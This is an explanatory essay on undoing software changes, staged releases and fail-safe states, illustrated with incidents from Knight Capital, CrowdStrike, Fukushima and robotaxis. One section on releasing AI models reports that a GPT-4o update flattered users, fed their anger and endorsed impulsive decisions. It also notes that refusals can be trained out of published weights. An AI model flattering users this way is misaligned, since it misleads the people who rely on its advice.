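Designers must also decide how long a compensation should remain available. Under some theories, the system discards it when the saga succeeds, while under others the system keeps it so that someone can reverse the work later. Keeping it is convenient for a customer who cancels a trip after two weeks, but by then other businesses may have acted on the booking. *Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…* (Helland, 2004) gives an example in which a booking takes a London hotel past a certain level of occupancy, so the hotel schedules more staff and orders more food. The greengrocer then arranges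 another delivery, and the shipping company buys more diesel. If the customer then cancels, it would make no sense to send an instruction down the chain to return the diesel.

Helland leaves each decision to the business concerned. The customer cancels with the hotel, and the hotel decides whether it is worth cancelling some of its food order. It may well keep the order, since other guests could take the room and the order is based on many bookings. This makes better use of local knowledge than automatic compensation, but it doesn't guarantee that the effects of the original booking will disappear, and there is some harm that none of these businesses can undo.

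### Undo for people who run an e-mail service

An organisation that controls a whole service and has a record of everything its users did can do more than compensate step by step. It can restore the service to its state before a mistake, correct the mistake, and rerun the users' work. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes such a system for e-mail, built for the staff who run mail servers because earlier research had traced 20–50% of system outages to operators' errors. For instance, an operator who misconfigures a spam filter may lose other people's mail for hours before anyone notices.

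The method has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the entire server, including its operating system, to a saved copy from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter, installs a different program or makes any other change.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats everything that users and incoming mail have asked the server to do since then, this time on the repaired server.

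For replay to work, the log must record what users asked for, because replaying an ordinary database log of what the faulty server did would repeat the server's mistakes. Brown and Patterson therefore placed a separate program between the users and the server to record each request before the server handled it. If the server wrongly rejected a message, the log still contains the message, and replay can deliver it.

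Replay can also change mail that users have already seen. Suppose the corrected filter removes a message that Maria read yesterday. The system compares what it showed her originally with what it would show her now, and puts a note in her mailbox explaining and apologising for the difference. If a folder she was using no longer exists, the system creates a replacement in a "Lost&Found" folder. It adds no note for newly visible messages or for changes to messages nobody had opened, since these are usually the improvements the repair was meant to bring.

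Maria may also have acted on what she read. If she deleted a message because of its contents and the repair changes those contents, she might no longer want to delete it. Like a conventional database, the system has no record of what a user's decision depended on, so it makes a conservative guess from the order of events and the messages involved. It cancels later actions that could have depended on the changed content, notifies her, and lets her decide again. To limit the disruption, it normally does this only for actions that destroy or overwrite something.

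The system treats rejected mail differently, because a final rejection notice leaves the organisation. It immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, and typically waits four hours before sending the final notice. If the operator finds the mistake within that time, replay delivers the message. After the final notice, replay must not deliver it, because the sender may already have telephoned or written to someone else. The wait works like the output commit rule but lasts much longer, because a person may need hours to notice a wrong setting, while writing a log record to disk takes a fraction of a second.

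Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users. The system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three and a half weeks of the log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of the storage equipment's limitations. Replay was only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so repeating half an hour of heavy use would take about 23 minutes. With 500 users, replay was 29 times as fast. Throughout the procedure, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new messages had to wait.

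These measurements show that the method's overhead is acceptable, but Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether it helps real operators make fewer or less serious mistakes. The method also covers only what happens inside the mail server. If Maria read a forged invoice yesterday and paid it, the system can remove the invoice and show her why, but she has to recover the money herself.

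## When can a software release be taken back?

Brown and Patterson's mail system rewinds a whole server, including its users' data. When a new software release turns out to be faulty, companies usually restore the old version of the program and leave the data alone. They can do this only after someone notices the fault, and by then the old version may be unable to read what the new one has written, or the broken machines may be unable to receive the old version.

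### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release gives a change to a small share of machines or users first, and to the rest only if no fault appears. Engineers call the first group the "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A typical release of an online service goes like this:

1. Engineers install the new version on about 1% of the servers, while the others keep running the old one.
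2. A monitoring program compares the two groups' error rates, response times and crashes.
3. If the new version stays within set limits for a fixed observation period, or "bake time", the release system installs it on a larger share, say 10%, and a new observation period begins.
4. If the new version exceeds a limit at any stage, the release system reinstalls the old one without waiting for a person to decide. This is automatic rollback.
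5. Once the new version runs everywhere, it becomes the version to which the next release would fall back.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, points out in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that staging limits how much damage a fault does. It doesn't make the fault less likely. Brooker adds that releases can remove the protection a service normally gets from spare capacity. A server that is down for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. With two such servers, either of which can do all the work, the figure rises to 99.3% if they fail independently. The second server doesn't help if engineers install the same faulty program on both at once.

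Reinstalling an old version on hundreds of servers takes time. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists several ways to avoid this, including "blue/green" deployment, in which a company keeps two complete sets of servers. The blue set runs the old version and serves the public while engineers install and test the new version on the green set. They then redirect users to green. If something goes wrong, they redirect users back to blue, which is still running. This is quick, but the company has to pay for both sets during the change. If both sets use the same database, switching back to blue doesn't undo anything green has written to it.

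A feature switch, usually called a "feature flag", is a control inside the program. Engineers install the new code everywhere but leave it inactive, then turn it on for selected users or regions, and can turn it off again without reinstalling it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google told customers it uses such switches to introduce a feature region by region, starting with its own internal projects. Flipping a switch can also go wrong. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) describes a configuration change in May 2025 that turned off a switch by mistake, and customers had trouble with rented computers for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

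### How many requests does a trial need?

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the canary. The new version fails on 1 request in 10,000, at random. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of requests in the trial, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

After one hour, *np* is 1 and the probability of catching the fault is about 63%. After three hours, the canary has handled 30,000 requests and the probability is about 95%. By then the canary will have failed three requests on average, whereas a release to every server would have failed about 300. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs 3/*p* requests to catch a fault with 95% probability.

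A trial with no failures can still miss a rare fault. If 30,000 requests produce no failure, engineers can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 has a 74% chance of going undetected in the same trial, and after the full release, at a million requests an hour, it would cause ten failures an hour.

These figures also assume that any failure stands out. Suppose the old version already fails on 1 request in 1,000, for reasons such as dropped connections. Then 30,000 requests would normally produce about 30 failures, give or take five or six, and three more would look like chance. To catch the fault with 95% probability, while raising a false alarm for only 5% of good releases, the trial would need about 1.1 million requests, which would take the canary between four and five days. Engineers would need far fewer requests if the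 fault produced a distinctive error message that they could count separately.

Faults may also be concentrated among a few customers rather than spread randomly across requests. If the new version fails on every request from 1 customer in 10,000, and the canary's first 10,000 requests come from 100 customers, the chance that one of them is affected is only about 1%, however many requests they send.

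### Faults that appear after the observation period

However many servers a canary release includes, it cannot catch a fault that appears only after the observation period. Suppose the new version slowly fills a server's memory and crashes it after five days. If the observation period is one day, the canary passes whether it contains 1% of the servers or half of them. Staging may still give a little warning, because the servers that got the new version first will also crash first. There is no such warning when a date triggers the fault. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions that a leap-day bug caused an outage of Microsoft's cloud service Azure on 29 February 2012. The engineers' attempted fix was incompatible with another component and caused a further three-hour outage.

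Staged release therefore assumes, as Brooker says explicitly, that a significant share of problems will appear within a reasonable wait. Brooker finds this plausible for faults triggered by customers' real data or behaviour, since these should appear fairly quickly. Subtler faults may take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait. The right waiting period depends on how long earlier faults in the same system took to appear and on how urgently customers need the change. Delay also carries risk, particularly when the release closes a security hole that attackers already know about.

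Brooker also asks what a trial should count. Most faults appear when the software does some work, so a canary that nobody uses can run for a week without revealing anything. Counting requests instead of hours avoids this, but customers do different things at different times. A fault in a payroll program's month-end routine won't show up in a million mid-month requests, so engineers would have to know in advance which requests matter.

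Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how faulty code can pass every stage of a release without ever running. In the official report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google explains that it had installed the new code region by region, but only a certain kind of policy change could activate the part that later failed, and none occurred during the release. When someone later entered such a change with some fields left blank by mistake, the system copied it around the world within seconds, rather than region by region, and the program crashed in every region.

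Releasing settings in stages did not protect Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' websites and applications. The service passes customers' settings through several stages and checks the servers' health at each. On 29 October 2025, an incompatible set of settings passed all these checks and then crashed servers worldwide. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the servers loaded the settings and reported success, but crashed later, when a background task cleared away old data. By then the release was complete, and the system had saved the faulty settings as its "last known good" copy, which it uses for automatic rollback. Restarting a server's main process took about four and a half hours because it had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings.

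Microsoft responded partly by adding stages and lengthening the observation periods, so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach every server instead of five to ten. It also made servers finish all the work on new settings before reporting success, so that a fault of this kind would show within ten seconds at each stage. The second remedy seems better where it is possible, because it makes the fault appear during the observation period without lengthening that period. Customers who change a security rule want it to take effect quickly, and Microsoft planned to shorten the 45 minutes again. To do so safely, it was adding an isolated process to each server that would try out new settings before the processes serving customers loaded them.

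People can also bypass the stages. Earlier that month, the same checks had stopped another faulty set of settings, but engineers bypassed the checks during a manual clean-up, causing an outage that mainly affected Europe and Africa.

### When old code meets new data

Even if engineers notice a fault in time, the old version may no longer work because the new one has changed the stored data. An engineering article from AWS gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. After an hour, some of the stored data is compressed. If the engineers then reinstall the old version, it will read the compressed data as if it were ordinary text and fail.

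A staged release can run into the same problem even before any rollback, because old and new versions run side by side and exchange data. In another example from the article, servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are working, and close the connection if no signal arrives in time. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds. Either version would work well alone, but during the release the old servers treat the new ones as failed and disconnect them.

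Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases, "prepare" and "activate". Suppose a service stores its data in a text format called XML, and its owners want to use another format, JSON:

| Version | Can read | Writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, original | XML | XML | |
| V2, prepare | XML and JSON | XML | to V1 |
| V3, activate | XML and JSON | JSON | to V2, but not to V1 |

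While the engineers are installing V2, the stored data stays in XML, so they can return to V1 at any time. Once every server runs V2, the engineers begin installing V3, which writes JSON. Servers still running V2 can read that JSON. If V3 proves faulty, the engineers go back to V2, which can read both the old XML and V3's JSON.

The method divides one irreversible change into two changes that engineers can reverse one at a time. They can't reverse both, because V1 can't read the JSON written by V3. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases, to be reasonably sure that nobody will need V1 again. It also checks that every server has received V2, because a server left on V1 would fail as soon as it tried to read JSON, and many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. The service must still be able to read XML until someone has converted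 all the old data.

For the five-second signal, the preparatory release makes every server tolerate a ten-second gap, and the second release introduces the gap. AWS tests such changes by installing the new version on half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling back in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every routine to run at least once. The article reports two tests that missed faults. In one, each service had only one server, and in the other, the engineers updated all the servers at once, so old and new versions never ran together in either test.

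Zhang and colleagues examined 123 failures that occurred during upgrades of eight widely used programs for storing and processing data on many computers. They excluded ordinary bugs in the new version. About two thirds of these failures came from incompatibility between the old and new versions. In 60% of these cases the versions disagreed about stored data, and in the other 40% about messages sent over the network. Some 67% of all the upgrade failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. Developers caught only 37% of the bugs behind these failures before release.

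One case involved HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. The new version could read a summary of the file system that an old version had saved, but it failed to fill in an index that the old format lacked, and then saved its own summary without that index. The next time it started, it couldn't load the summary, and all the files were inaccessible. Reinstalling the old program would not have supplied the missing information. More generally, Brooker says that rollback can't repair the damage once a faulty release has corrupted, lost or leaked stored data.

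The 67% may overstate how bad upgrade failures usually are. Zhang and colleagues took their cases from public bug reports, and they acknowledge that users who solved a problem by going back to the old version may never have reported it. Upgrade failures also made up only 7 of 198 randomly chosen failures in the earlier study. But many would be easy to find, because developers could trigger more than 70% of upgrade failures by running tests they already had across an upgrade between the right versions.

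Such faults still occur. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, built a program that generates upgrade tests, giving priority to those that save data in a format the new version has changed. It found 15 previously unknown incompatibilities in the latest stable versions of HDFS and two databases. Six crashed the whole group of machines, and four lost or corrupted data.

### Knight Capital: removing the new code made it worse

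Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a faulty software release caused it to buy and sell shares it didn't want. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its order-routing software still contained Power Peg, a function the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. In 2005, programmers moved the code that tracked this, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. The code for the new programme was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once activated it.

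Knight released the new code to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged release probably tested little anyway, since the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

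Knight's staff didn't know the cause and tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. One attempt was a rollback that removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working. But customers' orders still arrived with the switch set to "yes", which made the old code on those servers run Power Peg, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to an SEC press release (2013). It lost more than $460 million. The trades had been made with other firms, so no change to Knight's software could undo them.

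The old version had been harmless in July because no incoming order activated Power Peg. By August the orders had changed, and restoring the old code did not change them back. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

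### CrowdStrike: the correction could not reach the machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations install on their computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a file of new rules for detecting attacks, and Windows computers that received the file crashed. Han and colleagues put the number of crashed computers at 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the software tried to read past the end of its list, in memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

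CrowdStrike normally released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to customers who had volunteered to get it early, but it sent files of rules to everyone at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied partly on the success of four earlier sets of rules of the same type. None of those sets had used the 21st position, so their success did not show that rules using it would be safe. A small first stage would very probably have exposed the fault, since affected computers crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity.

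CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The file was already on their disks, and CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, to catch attacks that begin before other programs are running. Many computers therefore crashed again before they could download the correction, and technicians had to remove the file by hand, one machine at a time. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers online with the software was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update.

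Knight could still change the code on its servers, but the code it restored was dangerous. CrowdStrike had a harmless version of its file but couldn't deliver it to machines that wouldn't start. A rollback procedure that runs on the same machine as the new software needs some part that the new software can't break. CrowdStrike has since started releasing its rules in stages, with observation periods, and lets customers decide when and where to accept them.

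### Releasing an AI model

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, it can replace the model much as it would any other program. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. An update completed on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and endorsed impulsive decisions. Over the weekend OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

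*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, reports that the update's automated tests looked good before release and that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later concluded that this had been the wrong decision.

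A larger trial would not have helped, because a staged release catches a failure only if it is recorded as one when it occurs, and a user who enjoys flattery may rate a flattering answer highly. With ratings as the measure, more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings from users to train the update, and it thought this had weakened the influence that had kept sycophancy in check. Restoring the old model corrected later answers, but not decisions people had already made on the updated model's advice.

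OpenAI could withdraw the update because users reached the model only through its servers. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives up that control, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The developer can delete the files from its website and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone switch to the corrected one. CrowdStrike's customers wanted the faulty file gone, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software has good reason to keep whichever version does it best. They can also train that version further to remove its built-in refusals, even if the licence forbids it.

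Publishing weights is therefore a real action in Gray's sense, one that cannot be undone. This permanence helps people who depend on a model, because nobody can change their copy or take it away. A developer can still release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, smallest first, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. It could not have recalled a version it had published, but it could have withheld the larger ones. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. This can reveal many faults, but not what people will do once they can retrain the model without supervision.

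Companies also release models to their own researchers, who may use them to develop the next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes legal limits on this practice and announces first steps that Anthropic will take voluntarily. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main commitment: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that a law begin with perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

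Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can control, the waits would add only 84 days in total. He wants the company to stop developing such models without waiting for its competitors. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

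Häggström's calculation treats the wait purely as a delay. Its value as an observation period depends on what Anthropic examines during those 14 days and how soon a dangerous fault would show. Brooker's warning about unused software applies here, since two weeks without testing would reveal almost nothing. Intensive testing might find a great deal, but not a fault that appears only when the model does the research it is barred from during the wait. If Anthropic discovered such a fault afterward, it could stop using the model at once, but it would still have to trace and check any code, training data or experimental results that the model had already contributed to its successor.

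## What is a safe state, and does one always exist?

Stopping in a safe state requires less than rollback because it needs no log, saved copy or working older version. Knight Capital could have done this by disconnecting its router. No procedure can return a moving train to where it was a minute ago, so stopping safely is the only option. But this requires a state in which the machine does no serious harm, and not every machine has one.

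### How a broken wire can stop a train

Railways divide a line into sections and normally let only one train into each at a time. Many detect trains with a track circuit. A battery at one end of the section sends a small current along one rail, through a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail. The relay is a switch with an electromagnet. As long as current flows through it, the magnet holds up a metal contact and the signal can show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current flows through them instead of the relay. The magnet loses its power, the contact drops under its own weight, and the signal turns red.

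The signal also turns red if the battery runs down, a wire comes loose or a rail breaks right through, because each of these faults cuts off the current. If the train instead had to switch a current on to turn the signal red, the circuit would work equally well as long as nothing failed. But with a dead battery, it would show green while a train stood in the section.

Train brakes follow the same principle. Air pressure in a pipe along the whole train keeps the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a wagon comes uncoupled, the pressure falls, and a valve on each wagon uses air from the wagon's own tank to apply the brakes. Trucks use springs for this instead of stored air.

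The difference matters when a vehicle has to stay parked, because brakes held on by air pressure, unlike those held on by springs, weaken as the air leaks out. In July 2013 a driver in Quebec left a train of crude oil on a slope overnight, with one engine running to keep up the air pressure in the locomotives' brakes. The engine caught fire and firefighters shut it down. The air slowly leaked away, the few handbrakes the driver had set could not hold the train, and it rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

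A fail-safe design protects only against the faults its designers had in mind. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate a stationary train's wheels, so that current still reaches the relay and the signal behind the train stays green. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system is fail-safe only for a particular combination of faults, and that a single combination the designers haven't covered is enough to refute a claim about the whole system. A system with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs of faults and more than a million combinations in all. Car engineers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time.

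### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". Stolte and colleagues simplify this to any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, so a machine with no fault can also be in a safe state. Both definitions require somebody to decide how much risk is reasonable. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people as harm, so a car that blocks a junction for an hour does harm only if someone gets hurt as a result, for instance because an ambulance arrives late.

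A safe state for one part may not be safe for the whole machine. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with two electric steering motors, A and B. If A develops a fault, its safe state is to exert no force. If B can provide all the steering force the car's specification calls for, the car can carry on as before. If B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the car can carry on with reduced steering. If B is too weak even for that, the car is unsafe even though A is in its safe state.

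The machine also has to reach the safe state in time. The deadline is called the fault-tolerant time interval, which *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes as the time after which a failure becomes critical. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) splits the machine's response into detecting the fault and reacting to it, so the design is fast enough if

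detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time.

If a faulty steering motor would push a car out of its lane within 300 milliseconds, and the electronics need 100 milliseconds to notice the fault, they have 200 left to switch the motor off. The time allowed for reaching a safe state can also be zero, as in an example from *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015), where the safe state is "no current through the actuator", the part that produces movement. The design then has to keep the current from flowing in the first place, perhaps with two separate switches that would both have to fail before current could flow.

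At the other extreme, the safe state may take a long time to reach. For this case, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps people safe until the vehicle reaches the safe state. The designers set a maximum time for this mode, which counts as safe only because it is short. Some machines also have a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over while a safe state is still within reach.

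The mechanism that is supposed to make a machine safe can do harm itself. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, explains this with the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. Let δR(max) be the amount of risk that a safety function would remove if it never failed. The amount it actually removes is

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c).

The term δR(l), for "loss", covers occasions when the function fails to act, such as when an airbag doesn't inflate in a crash. The driver is then about as exposed as in a car without one. The term δR(c), for "corruption", covers occasions when the function acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. An airbag that inflates for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash, and if this happened often enough, people would be safer without airbags.

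Anyone who relies on a safe state is therefore making several assumptions:

- Engineers know in advance which state is safe after each kind of fault.
- The machine can reach that state before the fault does harm, and can stay there.
- The machine correctly recognises the situation it is in.
- The state is still safe when many machines enter it together.

The definitions in the standards concern one vehicle at a time, so they don't cover what happens when a hundred stop at once.

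### A fire door, a vault and an aircraft

Engineers may have to decide whom to protect before they can say which state is safe. In many offices, an electromagnet locks the exit doors. If the power fails or someone sets off the fire alarm, the magnet releases them so people can get out. A fire door fails unlocked, but a spring still pulls it shut to hold back smoke. A bank vault's bolts stay in place without power, so a thief can't open it by cutting the cable. Engineers call the exit door fail-safe and the vault fail-secure.

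Both designs have drawbacks. A thief can set off the fire alarm and walk through the unlocked door, and a clerk inside the vault when it locks is trapped unless it can be opened mechanically from within.

Computer security generally treats refusing access as the safe state. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Their main argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give a new employee access to a folder, the employee complains and the administrator corrects the mistake. If the system instead let in everyone except the people on a list, someone mistakenly left off the list would have no reason to complain.

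This default favors the owner of the information over the person refused access, who usually loses only a little time. But a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's allergy record may give the wrong drug long before an administrator answers the complaint. Many hospitals therefore let staff "break the glass," which means the doctor overrides the refusal and gives a reason, and the system records the access for later review. The hospital accepts some risk to privacy because refusing access could kill the patient.

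An aircraft in flight can't use either approach, because it has no state in which it can stop. It has to keep working after a fault, so its designers usually duplicate parts. For example, three computers may carry out the same calculation. If one gives a different answer, the other two outvote it. If only two are left and they disagree, the system can detect the fault but can't identify which computer is wrong, so it may switch itself off and leave the flying to the pilots.

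Stolte and colleagues distinguish four outcomes by asking whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well:

| Term | Is the system safe? | Does it still do its job? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, as well as specified | Two flight computers outvote a faulty third |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, but less well | A car with engine trouble drives on at reduced speed |
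| Fail-safe | Yes | No | A signal with a broken wire turns red |
| Fail-unsafe | No | It may or may not | A parked train rolls downhill |

Even a fail-operational aircraft has to land eventually. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but the other could fail too, so regulators limit how far it may fly from the nearest suitable airport, in many cases to three hours' flying on a single engine. In the terms of ISO 26262, the flight after an engine fails is an emergency operation, and the safe state is being on the ground. The airline has to plan every route so that the crew can land in time.

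### A stopped reactor is still hot

A nuclear reactor seems better suited to fail-safe design, because it can be switched off. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. If the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the reaction within seconds, much as the relay contact in a track circuit drops when the current stops.

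The reactor nevertheless goes on producing heat. The chain reaction splits uranium atoms into radioactive fragments, which continue to decay after it has stopped, and control rods have no effect on this. Just after shutdown the decay still gives off about 6 to 7% of the reactor's full power. A common approximation for the heat *t* seconds after shutdown, in a reactor that had been running for *T* seconds at full power *P*₀, is

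*P*(*t*) / *P*₀ ≈ 0.062 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)].

For a reactor that has run for a year, this gives about 6% of full-power heat one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. Reactors 2 and 3 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power. One per cent of that is 24 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly nine litres of water every second. Unless someone replaces the water, the fuel is eventually exposed, overheats and melts. The safe state of a reactor like this is therefore "shut down and cooled", and maintaining it requires water, somewhere to send the heat and, in most designs of that generation, electricity for the pumps.

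On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the power station off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as intended, and diesel generators started to power the cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. It disabled nearly all the generators, much of the equipment that distributed their electricity, and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept some cooling going for about a day and a half at reactor 3 and nearly three days at reactor 2. Then they stopped too, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived, and the staff used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, which had been out of service for maintenance.

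Reactor 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose into pipes running through a tank of water, condensed there and flowed back down to the reactor. A burst pipe could drain the reactor, so the designers made the control circuit close the system's valves if it lost power, since it could then no longer detect a leak. When the flood cut off the control power, the circuit signalled the valves to close, even though no pipe had burst and the reactor badly needed the cooling. Most of the instruments had stopped working, and the managers at the site believed for hours that the cooling system was still running.

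The safe state for the valves is closed after a pipe bursts but open when all other cooling has failed. The designers chose a response that was safe for the first fault, but it made the second far worse.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

A train that stops on the line has some protection because its wheels keep the signal behind it red, but a car that stops in traffic has only its hazard lights and the attention of other drivers. For many faults, an automated car is therefore safer at the side of the road. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should enter to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't finish its trip.

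Stolte and colleagues found that one ISO document treats a minimal risk condition as a safe state, while another distinguishes the two, so that a car in a minimal risk condition may still pose an unacceptable risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, describes a minimal risk condition as merely a stable, stopped condition whose risk, despite its name, need not be minimal in any objective sense.

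Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from reports commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the robotaxi. A human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which had nobody on board. Koopman's main times, counted from the robotaxi's own impact, are these:

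| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to reach its minimal risk condition |
| 5.8 s | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

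In between, it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure. The software had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact and then classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is reasonable. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise what they were. In Fowler's terms, this was a corrupt safety function, because a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused a severe injury of its own. At 1.78 seconds the robotaxi was already in the safest state available to it, but it then tried to reach a state that its designers had labelled safer.

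Koopman recommends that after a collision an automated car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier incidents, in which Cruise's cars had blocked traffic, may have influenced the design. That criticism had some merit, since a stationary car can hold up a fire engine. After a collision, though, the case for waiting is strong as long as a person answers quickly, because a short delay to traffic does far less harm than driving over someone.

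### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped before an intersection and others in the middle of it, where drivers had to swerve around them.

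Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, the cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Occasionally, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

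Such a backlog can grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose the remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 600, so almost no car has to wait. If a blackout triples requests to 1,800 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 every hour, and after an hour a car that asks for help waits 30 minutes. Cars then stand in junctions waiting for a check that normally takes seconds, even though each car behaves as it did before.

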